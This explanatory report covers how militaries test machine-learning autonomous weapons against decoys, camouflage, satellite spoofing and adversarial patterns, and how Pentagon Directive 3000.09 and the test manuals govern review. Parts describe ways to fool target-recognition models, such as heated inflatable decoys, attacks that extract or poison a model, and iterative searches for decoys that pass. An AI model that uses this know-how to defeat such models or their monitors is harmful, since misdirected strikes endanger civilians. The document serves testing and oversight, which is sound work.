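# Testing autonomous weapons against decoys, camouflage and spoofing

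## How a machine-learning weapon picks a target and how an enemy deceives it

Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, defines autonomous weapons as those that can choose and attack targets after somebody has activated them, with no further action by an operator. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the directive distinguishes these from semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only the targets or target groups that an operator has selected. For example, a missile that steers itself towards a tank picked out by a soldier is semi-autonomous, while a munition that flies into an area and finds a tank to attack by itself is autonomous.

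Many newer weapon designs use machine learning to recognise targets. Developers collect labelled pictures of tanks, lorries and empty fields, and a training program adjusts the numbers inside a model until its labels match the ones people gave. Enemies respond with countermeasures, meaning anything they do to make a weapon fail. These include old methods such as dummy guns and painted netting, and newer ones such as false satellite navigation signals and patterns computed to confuse image-recognition software. An armed force that wants to rely on a machine-learning weapon needs to know how it behaves when somebody is trying to deceive it, which tests on a range can only partly show.

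### One engagement from launch to impact

Suppose a unit launches a small winged munition towards enemy-held territory to destroy missile launchers. The idea is older than current AI. Kish, Jacques and Pachter (2005), in *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*, described weapons then in development that would "search, detect, classify, and attack" without an operator. One current example is Russia's V2U, a drone with a warhead of up to 3 kilograms. According to *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a study by the Washington research institute CSIS, the V2U reportedly finds targets with YOLOv5, a freely available object-detection network, running on a commercial Nvidia computer. The V2Us that Ukrainian forces recovered in October and November 2025 had no modem, so no operator could have been steering them. The study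 judges the V2U likely to be fully autonomous, but CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* holds that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy on the drone itself and that Russia has come closest.

The munition has to reach the right area, and most designs navigate at least partly by satellite. An enemy can jam the satellite signal by drowning it out, or spoof it by sending a false signal that the receiver accepts as real. The software can usually detect jamming and switch to another navigation method. It may not detect spoofing, and the munition then searches the wrong area, where the vehicles may not be the enemy's. UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Specifications of Russia’s AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone* describes how the V2U compares live camera images with stored photographs of the terrain. False satellite signals can't mislead that method, but smoke, snow or featureless ground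 might.

Once in its search area, the munition flies a search pattern while its sensor sweeps a strip of ground below. The enemy can fill that strip with decoys, which are objects or signals made to be mistaken for real targets. Each decoy gives the software another chance to err, and a munition that destroys itself on impact is lost if it attacks one.

The next step is detection, in which the software marks the parts of the image that may contain an object of interest. Camouflage works mainly at this step, by blending the launcher into its background or breaking up its outline. So do many adversarial patterns, which are computed to make a machine-learning model err. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) notes that many such patterns are conspicuous to people. *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026) found that a hull pattern hid some boats from camera detectors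 but never, in 420 attempts, got a hostile boat labelled as harmless, so hiding an object from a model is evidently a different task from making the model mislabel it.

The target recognition model then labels what it has detected, for example as a "launcher", and usually gives the label a confidence score between 0 and 1. A score of 0.95 does not necessarily mean that 95% of labels with that score are correct, and a decoy unlike anything in the training pictures can still score that high.

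The sensor determines what a decoy needs at this stage. An inflatable launcher may look real on an ordinary camera. An infrared camera detects heat, so the inflatable also needs a heater. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes thermal imaging good enough to help an operator tell whether a vehicle was recently active. Fabric reflects too little radar, so the builder adds metal reflectors that return a strong echo. A munition that combines several sensors therefore makes convincing decoys more expensive, though an enemy with enough at stake may pay for them.

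The software compares the score with a threshold set by the designer. If the threshold is 0.8, the software treats an object scoring 0.81 as a target, while the weapon flies past one scoring 0.79.

During the final dive the munition tracks the target from one video frame to the next. Smoke can break the track, and the tracker can switch to a second vehicle that passes close by. Some cheaper drones automate only this step. According to CSIS, the operator of a Russian Molniya chooses the target, and the onboard camera then follows a moving, high-contrast object without classifying it. Drones of this type cannot tell targets apart on their own, as the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* points out, so a decoy has to fool the person who picks the target. Some weapons also let an operator call off the attack before impact, but not if the enemy jams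 the radio link.

### Three failures

Attacking a decoy is mainly a problem for the commander, who has used up a munition without destroying the real launcher. Video of the explosion may persuade headquarters that the launcher was destroyed. If the decoy cost less than the munition, the enemy has also lost less money than the attacker.

A missed launcher is hard for a commander to notice, because when a munition flies over a camouflaged vehicle, usually nobody on the attacking side learns that it was there. Testers on a range know where every vehicle stands, so they can count the misses and compare the rate with the specification.

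Lawyers worry first about strikes on civilian objects, since the law of war permits attacks only on military objectives. CSIS lists civilian cars and minivans, alongside tanks and artillery, among the "target types" that ZIR, a Ukrainian software module, can identify. It also reports that in May 2025 a group of V2Us left its planned mission and attacked after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians. An enemy can make such errors more likely by disguising launchers as ordinary lorries. Developers who retrain the model to catch the disguised launchers risk teaching it to accept ordinary lorries as targets.

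Test statistics can hide these differences. Kish and colleagues score a sensor with a confusion matrix, a two-by-two table that compares what the sensor declared with what was there. They count everything that is not a target as a "false target", so a plywood dummy and a school bus count the same. An overall false-attack rate may satisfy the commander, who is counting munitions, but it is of little use to the lawyer unless the testers report attacks on civilian objects separately.

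### What a threshold can and cannot do

Suppose an enemy has 10 real launchers and 40 decoys in an area, and the attacker has enough munitions to strike everything the model accepts as a target. With a loose threshold, the model accepts 90% of the launchers and 30% of the decoys, so 9 of its 21 targets (43%) are real. With a stricter threshold, it accepts 60% of the launchers and 5% of the decoys, so 6 of its 8 targets (75%) are real, but four launchers survive instead of one.

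The enemy can undo much of the improvement without touching the weapon:

| Threshold | Decoys | Real launchers hit | Decoys hit | Share of attacks on real launchers | Launchers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 40 | 9 | 12 | 43% | 1 |
| Strict | 40 | 6 | 2 | 75% | 4 |
| Loose | 80 | 9 | 24 | 27% | 1 |
| Strict | 80 | 6 | 4 | 60% | 4 |
| Strict, with better decoys that pass 30% of the time | 40 | 6 | 12 | 33% | 4 |

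The 75% therefore depends on both the weapon and the particular decoys used, so a test report that gives the figure without describing the decoys is incomplete.

For a single munition the arithmetic is harsher, because the first attack ends the flight. Kish and colleagues derived the chance P that it hits the real target when the area holds one target and a random scatter of false ones:

P = p × (1 − e^(−qN)) / (qN)

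Here p and q are the chances that the sensor accepts a real target and a false target, respectively, when it meets one, and N is the average number of false targets in the area. On average, the munition would accept qN false targets if it could survive its own attacks and finish the route. As qN grows, P shrinks. Loosening the threshold raises both p and q, so past a certain point it lowers even P, the crudest measure of performance, because the munition too often attacks a false target before it reaches the real one.

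In the example, N is 25. At the best setting, the munition accepts the real target only 72% of the time, and it hits that target in about 54% of flights and a false target in 32%. Holding false attacks to 20% requires a stricter setting, which lowers hits on the real target to 48% of flights.

The method takes its inputs from intelligence about the enemy's forces and from the sensor's specification. This is reasonable if the enemy does nothing in response, but the enemy can partly control every term in the equation. By the same formula, doubling the false targets to 50 cuts the chance of a hit at the original setting from 54% to 41%. More lifelike decoys raise q, and better camouflage lowers p.

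### Why learned recognition is harder to check

The sensors that Kish and colleagues modelled compare each object with a stored template, which is a reference image or pattern. Someone who has the template can work out a good deal about what will match it. If the software looks for a seven-metre hull with a hot engine at the rear, an enemy could fool it with a seven-metre plywood hull and a heater at the rear. Testers can build the same decoy, and engineers can see which part of the matching rule failed to exclude it.

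A learned model gets its rules from training, which leaves them spread across a very large set of numbers, and reading the numbers does not reveal them. A model that labels every launcher correctly in a test may be relying on the launch tube, or on the track marks that launchers happened to leave in the training photographs. A decoy with good track marks but no tube would show which, provided that somebody thought of trying it. Armed forces want these models anyway because they perform well. *SAR ATR Analysis and Implications for Learning*, a paper by Bauer, Gonzalez and colleagues from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, reports that deep neural networks are highly successful on many benchmark sets of radar images, but that their "black box nature" raises concerns about how they reach decisions.

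An enemy cannot identify the weaknesses by inspection either, but may not need to. It can put out several kinds of decoy, see which ones draw fire and build more of those. An enemy who captures a munition and extracts its model can also search for an adversarial pattern by computer. According to CSIS, Ukrainian developers encrypt their onboard software to hinder reverse engineering. This should make such a search more difficult.

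The same study says AI can see through decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye, but it also lists inflatable tanks and false artillery among the things that confuse recognition algorithms. Both can be true if the outcome depends largely on whether the model was trained on similar decoys. Ukrainian engineers therefore often retrain their models on fresh battlefield data. However, *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) warns that even small changes to a dataset or training process can alter a model's behaviour in significant ways that are hard to understand, so test results may not hold after a model is retrained.

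### Testing, policy approval and legal review

Wood and Hamilton distinguish several processes that people often call "review". Testing establishes what a weapon can do and where it fails, but not how much failure is acceptable. Developmental testing takes place during design, to find faults and check that the weapon meets its specifications. The Department of Defense (DoD) gives guidance on it in the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025). Operational testing, under rules in *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), has representative users operate the weapon in realistic conditions to determine whether it works for its mission.

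Directive 3000.09 requires senior Pentagon officials to review certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. They check whether the weapon meets the department's requirements. One of these, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, is that it work as anticipated against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Test results inform the officials, who decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

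A legal weapons review determines whether a new weapon could lawfully be used. The United States has conducted such reviews as a matter of policy since 1974, and Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty supplementing the Geneva Conventions, requires the states that joined it to make the same determination. Legal reviewers and testers can reach different conclusions about the same weapon. A munition that wastes half its attacks on decoys in an empty desert may fail its specification and still be lawful to use there. A lawyer would have reason to object to a munition that meets its specification on average if its few errors fall on civilian lorries.

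All of these processes draw on the same evidence, which the Pentagon admits is incomplete. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* acknowledges that comprehensive testing has become challenging for many AI components. Deception adds to the difficulty because the enemy may use decoys that testers did not try. Specialists disagree about how much confidence a test can then give. They also disagree about whether senior officials should weigh the remaining doubt before fielding a weapon, whether armed forces should start experimenting now and learn from use, as CSIS urges, or whether some weapons should stay out of service because no test could remove enough of that doubt.

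## The case for approval before fielding: Pentagon Directive 3000.09

Supporters of Directive 3000.09 accept that testing will always be incomplete. They hold that a weapon may choose its own targets if senior officials first review evidence that it works against an enemy who fights back, weigh the remaining risk and take responsibility for the decision. They do not ask for proof that the weapon never errs, since soldiers and older missiles err too.

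There are good reasons to have people outside a weapon's programme decide whether to approve it. The engineers want to deliver the weapon and the commander wants to receive it, so both may accept thin evidence about decoys. A senior official depends less on any one weapon's success and may have to explain a disaster to Congress. Reviewing the weapon twice also helps. Before development, officials can insist on a plan for testing it against deception, while design changes are still cheap. Before fielding, they can examine the results.

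Approval also avoids the drawbacks of a ban. If dozens of missiles converge on a ship, for example, the crew may have no time to pick each target, and a ban could deny them a weapon that does it for them. Michael Horowitz, then director of the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty against weapons that operate without meaningful human control, thinks this is the wrong starting point.

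### From 2012 to the overdue update

Deputy Defense Secretary Ashton Carter signed the first version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), in November 2012. It already required testing against "adaptive adversaries" and two rounds of approval, and listed jamming, spoofing and decoys among the causes of failure. An amendment in 2017 changed only titles and references.

Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks approved the Department of Defense's reissued directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), on 25 January 2023. In the department's announcement, she cited "dramatic advances in technology" as a reason for the update. Horowitz called it "not a major policy change", and experts who spoke to Breaking Defense agreed that it clarified the process without adding major new limits.

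Some of the new wording matters for deception. Under the 2012 version, testing would "ensure" that weapons worked as anticipated against adaptive adversaries. Under the 2023 version, it must provide "sufficient confidence" that they do, and the adversaries are now ones "taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The new wording describes more accurately what a test can achieve and gives testers a better idea of the enemy they should imitate, but it also requires somebody to decide how much confidence is sufficient.

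CSIS reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, ordered the secretary of defense to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. The update was still pending on 24 July, when Tan (2026) argued for revising the definitions in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. As of 6 December 2026, the January 2023 text was still the latest public version, though the Pentagon may have finished an update without publishing it.

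### Which weapons need senior review

Under the 2023 directive, an autonomous weapon needs senior review unless it falls under one of four exemptions:

- Semi-autonomous weapons, provided they have no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously.
- Weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against sudden or massed attacks. An operator must supervise them, and they may fire only at objects such as incoming missiles, not at people.
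- Weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again under supervision and only against objects. The Pentagon added this exemption in 2023.
- Weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as some forms of electronic attack.

A munition that hunts for missile launchers by itself fits none of these exemptions, so it needs review. It would be exempt if it could attack only a particular group of launchers that an operator had selected.

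Three officials must approve the weapon before formal development, which for a major programme begins once the main technologies are mature. They are the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second most senior US military officer. The weapon needs a second approval before fielding, when the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. A working group supports these officials, with members from the offices responsible for testing, AI and legal advice, among others.

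| Subject | What officials verify before development | What they verify before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force | Demonstrations have shown that the weapon, its training and its doctrine allow this |
| Limits on an engagement | The design keeps attacks within the intended time and area, or else the weapon stops or asks an operator | No separate check |
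| Danger to non-targets | The design and planned use account for it | No separate check |
| Failures | The design minimises their probability and consequences | Safety and security measures are in place, along with monitoring for changes in environment, data inputs and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for tests in realistic conditions, including possible enemy action | Tests have assessed the weapon in those conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough |
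| Operators | No separate check | Training is adequate and the controls are easy to understand |
| AI principles | Plans exist to follow the Pentagon's AI ethical principles | Use of the AI will follow them |
| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A legal review is complete |

The requirements in the fielding column are weaker than they may appear. Officials must verify that the tests "assess" the weapon's performance under possible enemy action, but no item on the list requires a particular result. The column also has no separate item for danger to non-targets, even though test data on it would finally exist at this stage. The directive does require testing to be in keeping with the possible consequences of an unintended engagement, so a careful official could ask for the rate of attacks on civilian objects, but officials could also approve the weapon without it.

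In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials involved may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review. The clause does not define urgency or set a time limit. A waiver covers the two rounds of approval and their accompanying checks. The duties to test the weapon and to review its legality also appear elsewhere in the directive, so on a plain reading they still apply after a waiver. The 2012 version was clearer about the legal review, which its waiver clause expressly excluded.

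### What the directive requires on deception

The clauses on deception are scattered through the 2023 directive. The right-hand column below applies each to a munition that hunts missile launchers.

| Subject | Requirement | What it would mean for the munition |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Testing gives "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures" | Testers use decoys that the enemy could plausibly build, and change them after seeing which ones work |
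| Meaning of "failure" | Causes include "jamming, spoofing, decoys, other enemy countermeasures" | An attack on a plywood launcher is a failure even if every component worked |
| Design of the AI | The system is resilient "against adversarial attacks and spoofing" | Engineers deal with false signals and adversarial patterns during design |
| Reprogramming | Tests confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram the algorithms on new input data | Testers introduce an unfamiliar decoy and time the update |
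| Training | Operators and commanders understand the weapon's limits, including under enemy action | Crews know which decoys still fool it |
| Monitoring | The armed service that owns the weapon watches for changes that call for more testing | Somebody collects evidence of new decoys after fielding |
| Modified weapons | A modified version needs a new senior review if expected countermeasures "substantially differ" beyond the scope of the earlier approval | A new type of decoy may send the updated munition back to senior officials |

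The directive's definition of failure is its most useful definition for a tester. Without it, a manufacturer could argue that a munition that hit a convincing dummy had performed to specification. The directive also defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission. The mission requirement is necessary because a weapon that never fired would have no unintended engagements.

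The phrase "realistic and practicable" means that testers need not cover every trick a laboratory could devise, which no programme could afford. But it makes the result depend on intelligence about what the enemy can do. If analysts wrongly judge that heated decoys are too expensive for the enemy, testers can leave them out, and the munition will first encounter them in battle.

The directive requires a weapon to stop, or ask an operator, if it cannot complete an attack within the intended area. This safeguard should work against jamming, which the software can usually detect, but a successful spoof goes undetected and so triggers neither response. Testers therefore have to check whether the weapon can detect a false signal, as well as whether it stays within its boundaries.

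The reprogramming requirement is probably the best evidence that the Pentagon does not expect testers to foresee everything. Before a weapon is fielded, officials must see evidence that engineers can correct unintended behaviour discovered later. A munition fooled by a new decoy might be acceptable if its owners can field a sound correction within days. But the standard is "sufficient rapidity", which sets no number of days, and a quick correction may itself need testing and approval.

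### Does a retrained munition need a new review?

Suppose officials approve a munition for attacking missile launchers in open country. In the tests they reviewed, its target-recognition model accepted 5% of plywood and unheated inflatable decoys as real. After fielding, the enemy puts heaters in the inflatables, and the model accepts 30% of the new decoys. Engineers add pictures of heated decoys to the training data and retrain the model, which brings the figure back to 5%.

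Under the 2023 directive, a modified weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ so substantially from the approved ones that the approval no longer covers it. In this case the mission, environment and targets are the same, so only differences in the algorithms or expected countermeasures could require a new review.

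The directive does not define "algorithm", so it is unclear whether retraining changes one. Retraining may alter millions of numbers inside the model without changing any code. Since those numbers determine what the munition attacks, it seems sensible to treat the retrained model as a changed algorithm. But not every such change should count as substantial, because each update would then need two more rounds of senior approval, which would largely defeat the purpose of requiring rapid reprogramming.

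The better reading is that the munition needs a new review, because the countermeasures have changed. A heater defeats the infrared sensor, which the old decoys did not, and it made the share of decoys that fooled the model six times as large. The officials had seen no evidence about such decoys. An opponent of a new review could reply that a heated inflatable is still an inflatable decoy, and that the update only restored the performance that officials approved. That reply would be right if the original approval had covered inflatables with heaters.

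The directive does not specify who decides whether a modified weapon still falls within an earlier approval. The armed services submit weapons for review, so the service that wants the munition back in use makes the first judgment. It can ask the working group for advice but does not have to. Pentagon acquisition guidance must require a service to document its claim to any of the four exemptions, but the directive contains no matching requirement for a decision that an earlier approval still applies.

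Suppose that retraining also made the model worse at recognising ordinary lorries, raising the share it mistakes for launchers from 1% to 3%. In an area with 200 lorries, it would then treat six as targets instead of two. A higher error rate does not in itself require a new senior review, but the service must still test whether changes have degraded "critical safety features". Such a test would reveal the problem if the testers count ignoring lorries as a safety feature and have enough pictures of lorries to measure it.

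The new-review clause applies to modified weapons, so an unmodified munition that now accepts 30% of decoys as targets does not trigger it. Monitoring should lead to more testing, but a service that repairs its weapon may face more senior scrutiny than one that leaves it alone.

Officials could avoid much of this by writing an approval that covers more than one version of the model. The approval could name a family of decoys and set tests that every retrained model must pass, including a limit on attacks against civilian vehicles. An update would need a new review only if it failed the tests or faced a different kind of decoy. The directive appears to allow this because it ties new reviews to the scope of the earlier approval, but it does not require approvals to be written this way.

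### No number to meet

Critics are right that the 2023 directive contains no numerical standard. Phrases such as "sufficient confidence" and "acceptable levels" do not rule out a munition that wastes half its attacks on decoys. The directive makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for research priorities that include "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", but it does not set those thresholds. The same official oversees "concrete, testable requirements for all non-AI elements" of these weapons. For the AI, the corresponding duty is to write testable requirements for following the Pentagon's ethical principles, which include reliability, but the directive sets no maximum error rate for the model that picks the targets.

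Defenders reply that no single numerical limit would suit every weapon. A gun that shoots down missiles over open sea can tolerate false alarms that would be unacceptable in a munition searching a busy road. A programme could also meet a fixed limit by testing against easy decoys.

This is a good argument against one number for all weapons, but not against requiring each programme to state its own limits and choice of decoys before testing starts. If officials see the results before the limits are set, they may be tempted to call the results acceptable, especially if the weapon is late and a war is on. The review before development would be a natural time to set those limits, since officials already examine the test plan then.

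### The semi-autonomous exemption

A semi-autonomous weapon needs no senior review, even if it uses the same target recognition model as an autonomous one. Under the 2023 directive, the operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select a "specific target group", such as one particular formation of enemy tanks, and let the weapon find its targets within that group. A weapon does not count as semi-autonomous if the operator selects only a type of target, such as every tank of a certain model. Missiles that lock on after launch also count as semi-autonomous, as long as crews follow procedures that make it likely that only the selected targets are in view when the missile's sensor switches on.

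Between selection and impact, an enemy can move decoys into the formation or park the tanks among civilian lorries, and the missile may then hit something the operator never chose. The weapon still counts as semi-autonomous, because the definition depends on what it is intended to engage.

The 2012 version required that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms not start choosing new targets if they lost contact with the operator, as can happen under jamming. The Pentagon dropped that sentence in 2023, but a weapon is now not exempt from senior review if it has any mode in which it is meant to act autonomously. A drone built to choose its own targets once the enemy jams its radio therefore needs that review. Its designers may be able to avoid the review by describing the same behaviour as following a target group that the operator has already selected.

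Defenders of the exemption reasonably reply that an operator who selects a particular formation has usually seen it and knows something about what is nearby, which removes many of the ways a free-roaming munition can go wrong. The exemption also lifts only the senior review, so semi-autonomous weapons must still go through a legal review and realistic testing against adaptive adversaries. This argument is strongest when the operator's view is a few seconds old, and much weaker when the missile flies for half an hour towards vehicles that can move.

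Tan argues that people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means and that the definitions need an update. CSIS would extend them to software that combines sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike, and would treat that software as a weapon system. The current directive covers only weapon systems. A decoy that fools targeting software at a headquarters could misdirect many weapons at once. Whether that software received senior review would depend on how the Pentagon classified it.

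### The public record of reviews

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether senior review works, because there is little public evidence that anyone has completed one. According to a 2019 statement, no weapon had needed the review in the seven years since the first directive. Very little information has come out since. The 2023 directive does not require the Pentagon to publish approvals, refusals or waivers, so reviews may have taken place without being made public.

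Supporters can explain a low number of reviews. Most weapons in service may be exempt, and the prospect of a review may lead designers to keep an operator in charge of selecting targets, which would be a success for the policy. There is also a good reason for secrecy, since a published list of the decoys a munition failed to recognise would be very useful to the enemy.

However, the number would also be low if services labelled their weapons semi-autonomous to save time, and outsiders cannot tell these explanations apart. To help them, the Pentagon could publish how many weapons it has reviewed, rejected and exempted each year, and how many waivers it has granted, without helping anyone build a better decoy. Until it releases information like this, the argument for senior review rests mostly on the design of the process, because the public cannot see a case in which officials examined evidence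 about deception and rejected a weapon.

### Congress's attempt to write the rules into law

The directive is Pentagon policy, so the department can rewrite it or waive its reviews. Congress could use the annual defence bill to make the review process harder to remove. LawAI, an institute that studies AI law, describes the bill as one of Congress's most powerful tools for shaping AI policy.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft bill for fiscal year 2027, finished on 10 June 2026, would write the existing review process into law and specify criteria for testing, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Weapons would have to keep records of the data and logic behind their choice of targets, and the Pentagon would have to set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If drafters kept the directive's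 definition of failure, the repository would include attacks on decoys, giving testers some evidence of which decoys work rather than only guesses.

The draft would make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for ensuring that weapons work "as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". This wording is close to the directive's own and adds no numerical standard. The Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. A legal duty to test against adaptive adversaries will achieve little if the office lacks the staff and money to simulate them.

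The bill has struggled to pass for reasons unrelated to autonomous weapons. The House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate version the week before over the war in Iran. POGO, which monitors government spending and conduct, wrote in September that negotiators for the two chambers might have to work from the Senate committee's draft because the full Senate had not taken it up.

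On 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took a procedural step towards combining the defence bill with a measure to keep the government open after 11 December. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reports that Thune thought the defence bill had come together well enough to pass, but that the text of a deal was not yet out. The rules on autonomous weapons were not yet law, and the public could not see whether negotiators had kept them. If they become law, they will make the 2023 review process a legal requirement while the Pentagon is still under orders to update the directive that created it.

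## How test organisations measure resistance to deception

Senior officials who review an autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09 depend on evidence others collect. The company that builds the weapon tests it first. Government testers do the developmental testing, and the operational test agency of the armed service buying the weapon does the operational testing.

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), a Pentagon official with a separate staff, approves test plans for programmes on an oversight list and reports the results to the defence secretary and Congress every year. A weapon not on the list can undergo operational testing without DOT&E approving the plan. The list held 173 weapons in May 2025, and officials have since removed 90 programmes, according to auditors' figures in Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog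 warns* (2026).

DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) proposes to "greatly reduce, if not eliminate" the separation between contractor, developmental and operational testing. This makes sense for most faults, which are cheaper to fix early. But some separation is useful when testing against deception, because a developer who knows which decoys the operational testers will use can train the model on them.

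### Keeping some data from the developer

Department of Defense Manual 5000.101, in force since 9 December 2024, gives the rules for operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It divides a model's data into four sets. The last column below shows how these sets apply to the munition that hunts missile launchers.

| Data set | Does the developer see it? | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
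| Training | Yes | Teaches the model | Labelled pictures of launchers, lorries and known decoys |
| Validation | Yes | Checks learning and helps engineers tune settings | More pictures from the same sources |
| Test | Yes, and so do the testers | Shows what the finished model can and cannot do | Further pictures, possibly from the same sources |
| Independent test | No | Estimates performance in operations | New pictures, including unfamiliar decoys, places and weather |

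The independent test set must share no examples with the other three sets. It must represent realistic operations and allow for "spurious or erroneous inputs". It must also include both familiar and new kinds of example, and testers should score the two separately. In the earlier retraining example, the model accepted 5% of the original decoys and 30% of the heated ones. If the set contained equal numbers of each, the combined rate would be 17.5%, which is not the model's rate for either kind of decoy.

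The ban on using the same examples in training and testing does not rule out near-copies. Two video frames taken a second apart are different images, but a model trained on one is barely tested by the other. The manual therefore suggests that testers measure how similar the test data are to the training data. They also need to check whether the test data contain the combinations of features that the weapon will meet in the field.

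Testers can make these comparisons only if they have the training data, so the manual requires the programme manager to get them access. It also tells test organisations to seek access to the model's trained parameters when officials write the contract. If the Pentagon signs a contract without these rights, testers may have to rely on the developer's account of what data the model was trained on.

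An independent set also loses some of its value with use. When testers report that heated inflatables fooled the model, a good developer retrains it on pictures of heated inflatables. That improves the munition, but testers can no longer use heated inflatables to see how it copes with something new. Under the manual, the independent set should grow over time, so testers can add decoys that the developer doesn't know about.

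### Testing the model, then the munition

Testing a model by itself is cheap because testers can run it on thousands of stored pictures without flying anything. The manual names accuracy, precision and recall as basic measures. Accuracy is the share of all labels that are correct, and it can be very misleading when targets are rare. If 10 of 1,000 vehicles are launchers, a model that never labels anything a launcher is 99% accurate.

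Recall is the share of real launchers that the model finds. Precision is the share of the objects it labels as launchers that are real launchers. In the earlier example, precision at the strict threshold fell from 75% to 60% when the enemy doubled its decoys.

The manual also covers deliberate attacks on the model. Live fire testing, which examines how well a weapon destroys targets and survives attack, must include four kinds of attack:

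- Evasion, which means deceiving the model into a wrong result. Adversarial patterns are the usual example, but a plywood launcher also fits the manual's definition.
- Data poisoning, which means tampering with the data used to train or test the model.
- Interrogation, which means querying the system to learn about it.
- Extraction, which in AI security usually means stealing a model or its data. The manual's own definition is vaguer.

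The manual does not set a pass mark for any of these.

Some tests of the model alone are optional, but tests of the model inside the weapon are compulsory. Engineers may have to compress a model to fit the munition's small computer, and the compressed version can make different mistakes. The munition may also contain several models, and the manual requires testers to consider their combined effect. Testing the whole munition can show how its target recognition model performs if spoofing sends the munition somewhere unfamiliar.

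Testers also have to evaluate whether operators can predict what the system will do and whether they recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. For example, they could check whether a crew notices that the munition has started circling decoys.

Testing continues after fielding. The programme has to state in advance what would trigger new tests, and testers must support "timely detection of data drift", meaning a change in the data that the weapon encounters. New enemy decoys would be one cause. Drift will be difficult to detect for a munition that sends nothing back and destroys itself on impact, because the most useful pictures are lost with it. The manual also calls for being able to return to an earlier version of the software. That helps if retraining went wrong, but not if the new decoys fool the earlier version.

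The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, so it covers the munition's target recognition model. It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test procedures for them mature. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error which actions bring a reward. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists automated defensive weapons and electronic warfare among the uses of reinforcement learning, so the manual leaves out some military systems.

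The Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications*, a list with entries up to 10 July 2026, still showed the December 2024 manual with no changes. DOT&E wrote in March 2026 that it would "reexamine and overhaul" test policy and manuals, so a revision may be coming.

### Searching for the worst case

The AI guidebook advises testers to measure a model's average and worst-case performance separately. In traditional experiments, testers sample a few conditions and assume that performance changes smoothly between them. A gun that is accurate at one kilometre and at three, for example, is probably accurate at two. A learned model, however, may reject a decoy seen from 30 and 40 degrees but accept it as a real target from 35. According to the guidebook, traditional methods tend to make learned systems look more predictable than they are.

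The guidebook instead describes a search in which each result determines the next test. Testers could start with a heated decoy that scores 0.70 when the threshold is 0.80. They would change its temperature, angle or spacing slightly, keep any change that raises the score, and repeat until the model classifies the decoy as a target. A computer can do this thousands of times in simulation.

The tools for this kind of search assume that officials have already accredited the simulation, or accepted it as good enough for the purpose. If the simulation represents heat badly, the search may produce decoys that work only in simulation. Testers should therefore build the best decoys and fly the munition against them.

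The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems recommends using simulated enemy forces to probe a weapon repeatedly with different kinds of attack. It warns that the testers' assumptions about the enemy may be wrong. It also recommends that red teams keep attacking a weapon after it enters service, because many of the most serious failures are very rare.

Test teams can find some problems by analysing a system before it flies. The same guidebook describes a team that did this for an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. The team looked for commands that would be dangerous if they came at the wrong time, in the wrong order or not at all. The aircraft had already been through the required safety processes, but the team found 50 more safety-critical issues and made 49 changes to the test procedures. That study was about flight safety, but a team could use the same method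 to trace how a false position signal would affect each later decision.

#### Runtime assurance

Engineers can also limit the damage from a model's errors with runtime assurance, which adds a monitor that checks the system in operation and can override it. In the AI guidebook's design, the monitor switches from the learned model to a less capable but more dependable one when the learned model's output may be unreliable, for example because the input is unlike anything in the training data or because a tiny change to the image would change the output. In the munition, the monitor could block the attack instead.

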